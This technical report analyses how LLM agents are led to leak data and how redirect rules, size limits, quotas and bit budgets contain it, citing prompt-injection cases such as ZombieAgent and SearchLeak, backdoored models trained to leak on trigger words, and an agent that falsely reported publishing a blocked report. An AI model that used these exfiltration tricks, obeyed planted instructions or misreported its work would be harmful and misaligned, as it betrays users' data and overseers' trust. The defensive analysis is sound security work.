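- A redirect within one host can reuse the existing encrypted connection, and a proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot tell that the path has changed.
- A proxy's list usually contains every host that any program on the machine needs. A redirect can therefore take a request from a tool meant for one host to a host that only another program needs.
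- Clients often skip the proxy for loopback addresses. Docker's agent always connects to those directly, so its fetcher relies on its own address test there.
- A proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot remove credentials from a redirected request to another permitted host.

If a tool has a single destination, the operator can set it to refuse all redirects, including those the proxy would permit. The operator can also put the proxy behind the tool to stop programs that ignore the tool's rules.

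### Forwarding that is not a redirect

A page can move a browser to another address without a redirect. The server replies with status 200, which means success, and the page contains a line of markup or a script that loads a different address. A client that checks only for status codes in the 300 range will not detect this.

Whether a page's markup or script can redirect an agent depends on how the agent reads pages. A simple fetcher downloads the page and converts it to text, so neither takes effect. Anthropic says, for example, that the web fetch tool in its API does not support pages that JavaScript builds as they load. An agent that controls a full browser can be redirected in both ways, and turning scripts off would break a large part of the web. The operator therefore has to check every address the browser loads, either inside the browser or in a proxy.

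#### Images in the agent's reply

A chat program that displays an agent's reply may load any images the reply contains. The request then comes from the user's browser, so redirect rules in the agent's tools do not apply to it. Embrace The Red notes that Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat used a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the browser which hosts it may load content from. Browsers also check the host against this list after a redirect, so they block an image request that a permitted host redirects to an unlisted one.

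Email can create the same problem. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The user was entitled to the data, but displaying the messages could leak data to an attacker through images, because the designers had restricted who received a message but not what it would load.

#### Link previews

Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram often show a title and picture for each link in a message. To do this, the app requests the page as soon as the message arrives, before anyone clicks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that if planted text leads an agent to put private data in a link it sends through one of these apps, the preview request delivers the data to the site's owner. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable to this with its default Telegram settings.

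The request for a link preview can come from the messaging company's servers. It then never passes through the operator's proxy, so the operator has to prevent it by turning previews off. OpenClaw has a setting for this in Telegram. For Slack, Willison (2024) passes on Johann Rehberger's advice that a program can disable previews for each message it posts. Users lose a small convenience, and they can still leak the data by clicking the link. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let people control previews for each chat, so that chats with an agent can have stricter settings than chats with colleagues. Previews can also bring in hostile instructions, as Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) showed with page titles and descriptions that an agent read automatically.

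#### A permitted server that fetches for the client

A permitted server that fetches outside addresses itself, as a package proxy does, can pass data on without a redirect. The SearchLeak flaw (CVE-2026-42824) involved such a server. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, planted instructions in attacks of this type tell the model to put conversation data in an image address. In SearchLeak, the browser contacted only a permitted Microsoft server, which then requested the outside address.

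The browser received an ordinary reply from the host it had asked for, so no redirect policy would have helped. A Content-Security-Policy header that permitted that server would not have helped either. Unless the company running the server limits what the server will fetch, an operator has to block the fetching function with a path rule or remove the host from the allowlist.

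## Limiting how much a request can carry

The last premise in the case for the three controls is that a size limit bounds the loss when another protection fails. A limit always caps how much data a request can carry, but a small amount of data can still be valuable. For example, a limit that blocks a request containing a customer database of many gigabytes can still allow one containing the twenty-character password that opens it.

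### What an operator can limit

Some limits cap the size of a request's address, headers or body. Others cap the number of requests or the total amount of data an agent can send over a given period.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address length | Text in the path and query | Headers, body, further requests | Tool code or a decrypting proxy |
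| Header size | Cookies, tokens and any other labelled line | Address, body, further requests | Tool code or a decrypting proxy |
| Body size | Uploaded files and submitted forms | Address, headers, further requests | Tool code or a decrypting proxy |
| Number of requests | How often the agent can send | The content of each request | Tool code or a decrypting proxy |
| Total volume | All the data sent in an hour or a day | Anything small enough to fit | Any of these, or a network firewall |

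A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can count connections, but that count does not show how many requests were sent, because a client can send hundreds over one connection. Both this kind of proxy and a firewall can measure data volume fairly well, because encryption adds little to the length of a long message.

Software should refuse an oversized request. If it cuts the request to the permitted length and sends what remains, the first part of the secret still gets out.

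Limits on address length differ widely, even within one company. The late-2025 version of the web fetch tool that Anthropic runs on its servers refuses any address longer than 250 characters, enough for about forty English words. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* reports that Claude Code's fetcher accepted about 2,000 characters in October 2025.

Both tools also limit the size of the reply, but this does not reduce what an agent can disclose, because private data leaves in the request, before any reply arrives. Anthropic's server tool has a setting that cuts long pages short before they enter the model's context. The setting is meant to control cost, since a 500-kilobyte research paper can use about 125,000 tokens, the units of text by which Anthropic charges. Claude Code's fetcher downloaded at most about 10 megabytes and kept 100 kilobytes of text. A shorter reply has less room for planted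 instructions and links, but an attacker may need only a few lines.

### Allowing only requests that fetch

Operators of Codex's cloud agent can restrict it to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. HEAD fetches a reply's headers without its content, and OPTIONS checks which kinds of request a server accepts. According to OpenAI, the setting blocks all other methods, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE.

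This limits request size because requests with the three permitted methods normally have no body, which is the part that carries a file upload. The address and headers can still carry data. HTTP discourages a body in a GET request but doesn't forbid it, and explicitly allows one in an OPTIONS request. An operator who writes a similar rule for their own proxy should therefore also refuse any request that has a body.

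The method rule would stop the script in OpenAI's planted bug report, which uses POST. If the host is permitted, the rule would not stop the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), which studies models that someone has tampered with before release. When certain topics came up, the altered model looked up a user's stored details and put them in the address of a GET request that resembled an ordinary search. The rule also would not stop a GET request that does damage on arrival, as in TicketOracle.

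### Leak capacity

Leak capacity is the most information, in bits, that a permitted set of requests can convey to whoever reads them. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two possibilities, and two bits settle a choice among four. In general, a choice among M possibilities conveys at most log₂(M) bits. If an agent sends n requests and picks each from M that the reader can tell apart, it can produce M × M × … × M, or Mⁿ, different sequences. The capacity is the logarithm of that number:

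leak capacity = n × log₂(M)

If the number of options changes from one request to the next, the limit on the total is the sum of the logarithms for each request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same sum to an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out through the text the model produces. A verifier restricts which tokens it will accept at each step, and the number of acceptable tokens sets the most information that step can convey. According to the paper, real leaks are probably far smaller than this bound, but the bound holds for any encoding an attacker might invent, so the defender does not have to predict one.

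M depends on what the reader can see as well as on the agent. Someone with a server's full log can tell every address apart. In the Hugging Face case, an attacker who saw only download counts would have learned nothing from extra text in an address.

The formula assumes that the agent sends exactly n requests. If it can stop early, the number of requests also conveys information, but this adds less than one bit in total when M is two or more. Stopping early matters most when the agent has only one possible request. An agent that can fetch a single fixed page up to 1,023 times can convey 10 bits through the number of fetches alone. Even one permitted request can convey one bit, because the agent can send it or not. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accepts this as the minimum leak for the filter he designed, and aims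 to make leaks too slow to be useful.

Timing can add up to two further bits per request if the reader can distinguish four different delays before each one. In practice the signal is noisy. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice of four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and tried to infer that choice from the requests that reached their server. When each reference had its own address, the researchers were right in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. The figure was 73.5% when they relied on the number of requests and 58.6% when they relied on timing. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

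An operator can remove the timing signal by releasing requests at a constant rate, but this slows the agent. Rounding the sending times instead left about a fifth of the timing channel open in Metere's tests.

### A short key and a large file

An access key of 160 random bits is 20 bytes long. If an agent can fill part of an address with characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols (capital and small letters, digits and two punctuation marks), each character conveys six bits, since 2⁶ is 64. A megabyte, by comparison, is eight million bits.

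| What the agent can vary in each request | Bits per request | Requests for the key | Requests for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 characters | 12,000 | 1 | 667 |
| 250 characters | 1,500 | 1 | 5,334 |
| 4 characters | 24 | 7 | 333,334 |
| A choice among 36 fixed addresses | about 5.17 | 31 | about 1.55 million |

Cutting the limit from 2,000 characters to 250 makes the theft of a megabyte eight times slower. It does nothing for the key, because one address of 250 characters has room for nine such keys. (In a real tool the scheme and host use up some of the 250, but this changes little. With `https://docs.example.com/` at the front, 1,350 bits remain.)

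Even with a limit of four free characters per request, the key can be sent out in seven requests, and an agent reading documentation might send that many in a minute. At one request per second, sending the megabyte would take almost four days. With the 36 fixed addresses, the megabyte would take almost eighteen days and the key half a minute. Per-request limits therefore hinder bulk theft far more than the theft of a short secret. To protect a key, the operator must also limit the number of requests or the total volume.

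On its own, a limit on total volume has to be very small to protect a key. A firewall that lets out one megabyte a day could let out 50,000 keys of 20 bytes each, minus the space that addresses and headers take up. Such a cap still helps protect source code and databases.

Keeping the total below 160 bits may not be enough either. If 100 bits of the key leak, about a billion billion possibilities remain. Nobody could try them all on a login page, but an attacker who can test guesses on their own computers might. Many secrets are also much shorter than a key. Whether a patient has a certain disease is one bit. A six-digit login code holds about 20 bits, so four requests to the fixed addresses would convey it.

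### ZombieAgent

In 2025 the security company Radware found a way to get private data out of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can search a user's email. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains that a planted email led the tool to put private details into a web address and open it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed it. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open links only exactly as supplied.

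On 8 January, Radware (2026) announced that its researchers had since found a way around that rule. The attacker prepared a set of fixed addresses, each standing for one letter, digit or space. Planted instructions led ChatGPT to spell out private text by opening these addresses one after another. ChatGPT did not compose any of the addresses, and no request revealed more than one character.

With 26 letters, 10 digits and a mark for the space, each request could carry about 5.2 bits, so the 160-bit key would again need at least 31 requests. Spelling out the key in hexadecimal is less efficient because it uses only 16 of those symbols. The key has 40 hexadecimal characters, so it would take 40 requests. A person's name might take a dozen.

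A limit on address length would not have stopped the attack, because every address was short. A filter that scans each request separately would also have missed it, because no single request contained the whole secret. A cap of ten requests would have stopped the attack after ten characters. That is enough to protect a key, but a short surname would still leak in full. *Silent Egress* (2026) tests the general tactic of splitting a secret across requests.

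Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. Radware does not describe the fix. On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published an account of checking addresses against an independent index, but it is unclear whether that check fixed this flaw.

Refusing repeat visits, as Johann Rehberger suggested for OpenAI's index, considerably reduces how much data an agent can send through a small set of addresses. If the agent can open each of 36 addresses only once, it can send at most about 140 bits however it orders them, which is not enough for the key. Claude Code's fetcher had a similar safeguard when *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* described it. It kept each page for 15 minutes and could answer a second request from its own copy. An attacker can get around this limit by preparing more addresses. With 1,000 of them, the agent can send the key in 17 requests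 without repeating any.

### Request quotas and volume budgets

How strict a quota is depends on the period and the traffic it covers. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of fetches where leaks are a concern, and its server tool has a `max_uses` setting for this. The late-2025 version had no default limit. The setting applies to a single API request (one call from the programmer's software to Claude), and a chat program normally makes at least one request for each message the user sends.

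Suppose the programmer permits five fetches per call and the conversation contains 36 addresses that Claude can open. One call can then convey about 26 bits, so seven calls are enough to send the key. To limit the whole conversation, the programmer has to count fetches across calls and lower the per-call limit as the total allowance runs out.

Even a quota for each chat would not have contained ZombieAgent. Radware showed that a shared file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats. The attack then ran again whenever the user sent a message, including in new chats, where the quota would have started afresh.

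An attacker doesn't lose progress when a quota resets. Liang and colleagues built software to infer what users were asking, which saved its findings on the attacker's server and resumed when the agent came back. Zhang and Pei modeled, but did not observe, how small leaks might add up over a conversation in which each successful turn reveals at most two of ten facts about a user. In their model, the attacker has about 7.8 facts on average after five turns if the user always continues, and about 0.8 if the user has only a one-in-four chance of continuing at each turn.

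Other ways of dividing the count have the same weakness:

- If each agent has its own quota, a task that starts ten helper agents has ten quotas.
- If each tool has its own, as Zhang and Pei propose, an agent with a web fetcher and a command line has two.
- If each destination has its own, an attacker who can read what several permitted sites receive can use the allowance for each.

Separate quotas still help the operator notice odd behaviour in one tool, but the operator also needs a total across all of them. The egress proxy is a good place to keep this total if all traffic passes through it. The proxy should add up everything sent on behalf of one user or one set of credentials, and the operator has to establish which agents belong to that user without relying on what the agents report.

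#### Counting bits instead of requests

Metere gives each destination a budget in bits. His filter estimates how much hidden data a message could hold, counting six bits for every character of text that looks like encoded data. The budget refills at a steady rate, and when it runs out, the filter delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

A refilling budget slows a leak without ending it. If the budget holds 64 bits and regains 8 every hour, the whole 160-bit key can leak in 12 hours. Whether that is slow enough depends on how long the key remains valid. If an operator issued keys that expire after an hour and limited requests to a total of 50 bits in any 60 minutes, at least 110 bits of a key would still be unknown when it expired. The limit has to cover a rolling hour, because if the counter resets on the hour, a key issued at 10:30 can leak 50 bits before 11:00 and another 50 after.

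A budget this small is impractical for an agent that composes its own addresses, since one address with 250 free characters could carry thirty times that amount. It suits a tool that offers few choices. If the model only names one of 500 concerts and the software builds the address, each lookup conveys about nine bits. Five lookups an hour stay within the budget, and sending the key would take 18 lookups.

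Counting requests can also overstate how much an agent could leak. Liang and colleagues propose a defence in which software fetches every page that a site links to, whatever the user asked, and the agent then chooses among the stored copies. The site's owner can no longer see which page the agent chose. In their tests, the defence multiplied page fetches by 4.3 to 4.5, yet the attacker's score for reconstructing the topics of users' questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A quota set for ordinary browsing might have blocked this defence. Leak capacity depends on how many of the requests result from a choice the agent made with private data in its context.

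### Data that a limit misses

If only one part of a request is strictly limited, an agent may send the data in another part. If a proxy caps addresses at 250 characters but ignores headers, one 4,000-character header can carry sixteen times as much as the address. A model cannot put data in headers that a tool writes itself, but a program started from a command line can usually send any header it is given. The safest rule for a proxy is to pass on a short list of expected headers and remove the rest.

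Traffic outside the web request needs counting too. The name in a DNS lookup can hold up to about 250 characters, and a counter for web requests will not include it. Each redirect a client follows should also count against the quota. Metere's filter examines the text of a message but not the structured parts or the delivery details around it, which he says need separate checks.

An operator can find gaps in the size limits by sending harmless filler to a server they own, first in the address, then in a header, then in the body, each time slightly above the limit. Uploading a large file tests only the body limit.

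#### Compressed data

An agent with a command line can compress a file before sending it. Source code often shrinks to a quarter of its size and repetitive logs shrink much further, so a body limit of one megabyte may let out four megabytes of code, even though the leak capacity is still eight million bits. An operator estimating how much of a codebase could leave in a day should compare the limit with the compressed size of the code. A random key does not compress, so the table's figures for the key stay the same.

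Compression also hides text from filters that look for passwords or customer names. A filter can expand the data first, but it needs a limit on the expanded size, because a small compressed file can expand to fill a machine's memory.

A language model can also shorten material by picking out what is worth stealing, which a compression program can't do. If an attacker wants the price in a hundred-page contract, the agent can find it and send only those seven digits.

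### False alarms

A tighter limit blocks more legitimate requests. Cloud storage services often give out signed addresses, which are temporary download links with a long code at the end that proves the link is genuine. These links can be several hundred characters long, so a 250-character limit blocks many of them. A filter that looks for random-seeming text will also flag them, because the code is meant to be unpredictable.

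Request limits are particularly hard to set for coding agents, because no threshold for length or randomness can separate a stolen 160-bit key from a Git commit identifier. Git has traditionally identified each commit by a 160-bit number, written as 40 hexadecimal digits, so a request for a commit on a code-hosting site can contain a string as long and as random-looking as the key.

Zhang and Pei recommend quotas on the randomness of the values in an address, but they did not test them. Metere tested a filter that measures randomness, and he acknowledges that it can flag a harmless attachment or a random identifier. He advises operators to have it only log its findings at first, so they can learn what normal traffic looks like. In that mode, it flagged every message in which he had hidden data as a block of encoded text, but let them all through. When he set it to block, none of the hidden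 data arrived. Metere works for the company behind the software and wrote the test attacks himself, so these results are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against other people's attacks.

Security researchers faced the same problem long before agents. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), Borders and Prakash argued that systems which search outgoing traffic for known confidential text cannot recognise that text once somebody has encrypted or disguised it. In a related patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, Borders proposed measuring how much information could be leaving and capping that amount.

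The method counts only data that the sender chose. Most of a web request repeats earlier requests, follows from the HTTP standard or copies something a server has just sent. Borders's software excluded all of this, which made up 98.5% of the bytes in real browsing traffic. A limit on what remains can therefore be much lower than a limit on total volume without blocking ordinary work.

For agents, this method removes most of the trouble with signed addresses. If a storage service has just supplied a 600-character link and the agent opens it unchanged, the agent chose none of those characters, so the software can count just one bit for the decision to open it. If the service supplied eight links, the choice among them counts as about three bits. The same method would have counted about five bits for each address opened in the ZombieAgent attack, even though the attacker had supplied every address.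 But the software has to record which addresses came from which replies, and a proxy can do that only if it decrypts the traffic in both directions.

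## What experiments on agents show

Disclosed flaws show how a control can fail, but not how often a misled agent sends data or how often a working control stops it. Four studies from 2026 counted such cases. In *Silent Egress*, researchers at eBay planted instructions in web pages and recorded what an agent sent out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attacked TicketOracle while it ran on each of seven models. Zhang and Pei trained models to leak data once installed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compared several ways of restricting a coding agent's network access, using both attacks and legitimate uploads.

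| Study | Models | Scale | Network controls tested | Network controls only recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Egress* | qwen2.5:7b | 480 attack runs, 270 defence runs | Allowlist, filters on addresses | Redirect-chain analysis, rate limits |
| Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian | Seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Ten attempts per model and scenario | None | Allowlist, refusal of unsafe redirects and private addresses |
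| Zhang and Pei | Three open models | 1,000 triggering questions per configuration | None | Allowlist, quotas on volume and randomness |
| Singh and Srinivasa | One local Gemma model | 410 runs in the two main experiments | Destination rule, no network, delivery of approved requests only | None |

### How often agents sent the data

The agent in *Silent Egress* ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. In each run, a user asked it to summarise a web page. The software loaded the page and put its text into the model's context, next to a made-up access key. The page contained an instruction to send the key to a server the researchers controlled.

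The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 configurations 30 times. The agent contacted their server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where it was told to send the key whole, but in only 185 of the 240 where it was told to split the key.

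In about 400 of the 423 successful attacks (95%), the agent's final answer to the user looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the answers would have missed them. The researchers ran another 120 trials with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the server. That rules out stray traffic but little else, because a harmless page would not have given the agent the server's address.

The 88% comes from a setup that the researchers acknowledge favoured the attacker, so it is not an estimate for any real product. The key was already in the model's context, the system prompt contained almost nothing except the format for tool calls, and nobody had cleaned the page's text. The researchers also used simple instructions, and argue that more capable models might leak more because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

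The TicketOracle results suggest the opposite. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried each scenario ten times, typing each attack directly into the chat. The table shows how many attempts succeeded under the ordinary system prompt, which set no limits on addresses.

| Model | Probe an internal port | Read users' records | Change records, with confirmation | Change records, with an empty reply |
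|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but the zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are weaker evidence than they look. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so an early refusal could have influenced later ones. Claude's refusals of the port probe, for example, went from long explanations to almost single words. Unless the reply was empty, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant repeated the result to the attacker, so a request that went out but never appeared in the chat would have counted as a failure.

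Under the ordinary prompt, the planted concert review worked in six of ten attempts on Llama and five of ten on GPT-oss. Under the stricter prompt, which listed the permitted addresses, it worked in all ten on Llama and none on GPT-oss. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. But they also changed the review for that test, adding a false claim that the list had grown, so the prompt may not be the cause. The result is not evidence against allowlists enforced by software, because this list existed only as text in the prompt.

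A model's resistance to attack doesn't help if the model itself has been trained to leak data. Zhang and Pei trained three open models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, to leak data when a question contained ordinary words from a field such as video streaming or elder care. They used 2,500 training examples for each trigger. Depending on the model and the trigger, the leak began in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggering questions. Triggers of two or more words caused a leak in at most 0.3% of unrelated questions. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by about 1%, so someone trying one out probably wouldn't notice the change.

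These figures count the tool calls that the models issued, not the data that reached a server. An allowlist would therefore have left the 94.3% unchanged, even while blocking every request to an unlisted server. The researchers did not test an allowlist. They tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, but only on text returned by searches, so neither filter examined the outgoing request that contained the user's details. The researchers recommend allowlists for search tools but call them impractical for agents that need to consult a wide range of sources.

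### What the allowlist test established

*Silent Egress* tested defences on one of the 16 configurations, with 30 runs for each defence. In that configuration, the instruction was in the page's body, the link was direct and the agent was to send the whole key.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send | Runs in which a request arrived | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 1.000 |
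| Hardened prompt | 20 | 20 | 0.667 |
| Delimiter tags | 30 | 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 17 | 17 | 0.567 |
| Allowlist | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomness filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt told the model never to follow instructions from web content. It helped, but the agent still leaked in two-thirds of the runs. Delimiter tags, which mark where outside text begins and ends, made no difference by themselves. Adding them to the hardened prompt resulted in three fewer leaks in 30 runs, which could easily be chance.

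The allowlist result is the clearest in the table, because the agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs and the software blocked it every time. The true leakage rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 30 runs would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 10%.

The main uncertainty, more than chance, is what happens when an attacker can read what a permitted host receives. The list had four entries, the software required an exact match, and the researchers chose a test address that was plainly not on the list. A working comparison refuses such an address every time, so 3,000 runs would have produced the same zero and a much lower upper bound without resolving that uncertainty. The researchers warn about compromised legitimate sites, hijacked subdomains and open redirects, but they tested none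 of these against the list. They also did not measure how much legitimate work the list would have blocked.

The zeros for the keyword and randomness filters are much harder to interpret. Both filters run when the agent calls the tool, after the model has decided what to send, so the number of attempts should have stayed close to 30, but it fell to seven with the keyword filter and to none with the randomness filter. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the randomness filter was active, but the set-up they describe gave the model no way to know about the filter. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes disguised the key. A disguised key should have got past the filter and reached the server, but no request arrived.

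The randomness filter would not have caught the key in the paper's worked example. It blocked values longer than ten characters with a Shannon entropy above 4.0 bits per character, a measure of how varied the characters are. In the 20-character example key, two characters appear three times each and fourteen appear once, so its entropy is 14 × (1/20) × log₂(20) + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3), or about 3.85 bits per character. If the defence test used a similar key, something other than the filter produced the zero result.

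### Secrets sent to an approved destination

Singh and Srinivasa tested a case that the allowlist experiment left out, in which an attack sends data to an approved destination. Their coding agent had to upload status reports to an approved service, and some attacks told it to send a secret there too. Other attacks named an unauthorised server or tried to change protected files. The researchers ran both servers, put a new secret in each run and counted what arrived, so they did not accept a "blocked" entry in a control's log as evidence.

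One pilot ran seven attack tasks twice each. Without controls, the secret went to an unauthorised server in three runs and to the approved service in two. A guard that checked destinations stopped all three leaks to the unauthorised server but neither of the leaks to the approved service.

A larger experiment tested five arrangements on 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, again with two runs each. In the table, harm means that a secret reached either server, a request reached the unauthorised server, or a protected file changed.

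| Arrangement | Attack runs with harm, of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| Guard that checks destinations and protected files | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Guard and sandbox, with a mediator that delivers approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets in each request | 2 | 24 |

Removing the network prevented all observed harm, but the 12 ordinary runs that needed to upload something failed, and no other ordinary runs did. The mediator, a program outside the sandbox that works much like an egress proxy, allowed those uploads again. It also delivered secrets to the approved service, because it checked each request's destination but not its contents.

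The search for secrets blocked any request containing a complete line from a file of secrets. In two runs the agent sent only the secret value, without the label in front of it, so the search found no match. Both runs came from the same task, an example of how little independent evidence the counts provide. The researchers also wrote the tasks themselves, had already explored them, and set the model to vary its output as little as possible. The bound for 30 independent runs therefore can't simply be extended to these 36.

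A smaller test with NVIDIA's OpenShell showed the same pattern. With the network closed, none of 12 attack runs did harm, but only two of four ordinary runs succeeded. When the researchers added a mediator and a guard that uses the agent's own model as a judge, all four ordinary runs succeeded, but two of the seven scored attack runs leaked. The researchers did not score the other five attack runs because the judge failed. If all five had been harmful, the total would have been seven of 12.

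Restricting the content of the message worked better. In a separate test, the mediator accepted only four exact versions of one status report, which limits a leak to two bits per delivered report. It refused both attack runs and both legitimate ones, because the agent had typed each line break as a backslash and the letter n. After every refusal, the agent claimed it had published the report, so an operator has to check the delivery record instead of the agent's account.

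A more tolerant version, which treated different notations for a line break as equal, delivered both legitimate reports and still refused both attacks. This result is promising, but it comes from only four runs with one fixed message. The tolerant version also ignores spaces and line breaks inside the encoded part of the report, so an agent could hide data in the spacing unless the mediator sent its own standard copy of the report.

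### Redirect policies and size limits

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied redirect policy or request size limits on current models. The "redirect detection" condition in *Silent Egress* blocked numerical addresses, eight domain endings that the researchers considered suspicious, and paths with words such as "steal" or "collect". It neither followed nor refused redirects, although the abstract describes "redirect-chain analysis" as considerably more effective than defences in the prompt. The filter almost certainly caught the test address because the researchers had put "collect" in it, since the address was not numerical and ended in .net, which was not among the eight. An attacker could have avoided the filter by choosing another word.

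In half of the main experiment's runs, the link led to the hostile page through up to three redirects. The agent contacted the researchers' server in 213 of those 240 runs, compared with 210 of the 240 runs with a direct link. A fetcher that refused redirects might have kept the hostile page from the model in all 240 redirected runs, but nobody tested this. The redirects also came before the leak, so the experiment did not cover requests that already carry the key and then follow a redirect to an untrusted server.

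Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how current fetchers respond to an endless loop of redirects. In tests with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, OpenAI's fetcher followed one redirect, Anthropic's followed nine, and xAI's made 57 to 77 hops across parallel requests, so the vendors evidently set different limits. The test involved no attack or private data, however, and a loop does not show whether a fetcher checks a new host before contacting it. On size caps, the study found only that xAI's service used just the first half megabyte of a page, which concerns replies rather than requests.

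Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service answered later questions about a page from a stored copy for about 30 minutes, without contacting the site again. That should slow an attack such as ZombieAgent, in which the agent repeatedly opens the same few addresses. But the services treated addresses with different endings as different pages, so an attacker could avoid the stored copy by preparing several versions of each address. From 17 October, Anthropic's fetcher also made a new request each time for pages marked as not to be stored, and an attacker can mark pages that way.

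In one task from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a coding agent must write a fetcher with an allowlist. The safe solution checks every redirect against the list, while the vulnerable one checks only the first address. Both pass the task's tests, because no test includes a redirect to an unlisted address. An operator's own fetcher could pass ordinary tests with the same flaw.

#### Problems in the figures on split secrets

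The closest thing to a test of size limits is the condition in *Silent Egress* in which the agent split the key. The researchers measured how often sensitive data appeared in the first request, and how often it appeared in any of the first three:

| How the agent was to send the key | In the first request | In the first three requests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| In four pieces | 0.263 | 0.158 |

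The three-request figure can't be right under the paper's definition. A run counts if any fragment of the secret appears in the requests examined, so every run that counts after one request must also count after three, and the figure should be at least 0.263. The first-request figure matches the detailed results, which add up to 63 of 240 runs, so the error is probably in the three-request figure or in how the researchers calculated it.

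Even 0.263 is puzzling, because the agent contacted the server in 77% of the runs with a split key, and its first request was supposed to contain a fragment. Either the model often sent the wrong text or the software was looking for larger pieces than the definition says. The researchers also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, but give no value for it. In their worked example, four pieces of four characters each carry only 16 of the key's 20 characters. The experiment shows that a small model is worse at sending a key in pieces than at sending it whole, but not how much of a key an attacker would recover or what a stricter size limit would change.

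Zhang and Pei's estimates of how leaks add up over a conversation should be read with similar care. Multiplying their 97.0% activation rate by the 81.2% of hostile replies that got past ranking and LLM Guard gives a 78.8% chance of success per turn. At two facts per success, five turns leak about 7.9 facts if the user always continues, close to their estimate of 7.8. If the user has a one-in-four chance of continuing at each turn, the same calculation gives about 2.0 facts, but they report 0.8. An operator who based a quota on the lower figure could underestimate the leak.

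### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in *Silent Egress* did not change when the researchers switched on a defence, and Singh and Srinivasa excluded adaptive attackers from their study. A real attacker who fails can try something else. The TicketOracle review that defeated the stricter prompt on Llama had been tailored to that prompt, which suggests how much adapting matters.

In the other experiment, by Zhang and Pei, a hostile server tried to steer conversations towards more private details. When it simply added a request for those details to its replies, 40.3% of the replies got past ranking and NeMo Guardrails, and 27.1% got past ranking and LLM Guard. The researchers then trained a model to rewrite the replies so that they ranked well and only hinted at the request, and the rates rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. A filter's score against a fixed set of attacks can therefore greatly overstate its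 protection. An attacker can't get past an exact allowlist by rewording a message, but can still look for a permitted host that passes data on.

Standard tests are poorly suited to finding such hosts. According to *IPI-proxy* (2026), existing benchmarks plant instructions on ready-made pages that an agent with a strict allowlist can't open, so the agent passes without encountering the attack. The paper presents a tool that instead inserts the instructions into real replies from permitted sites, using 820 attack texts from six benchmarks.

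A test of the three controls could combine that tool with the scoring in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which counts a leak only if the attacker's server records it and separately notes whether the agent recognised the attack. Researchers would run the same tasks with redirects followed, rechecked or refused, and with several limits on the size and number of requests. They would need to measure how much of each secret reached the attacker, let the attacker revise the attack after each failure, and count the legitimate tasks that each setting blocked.
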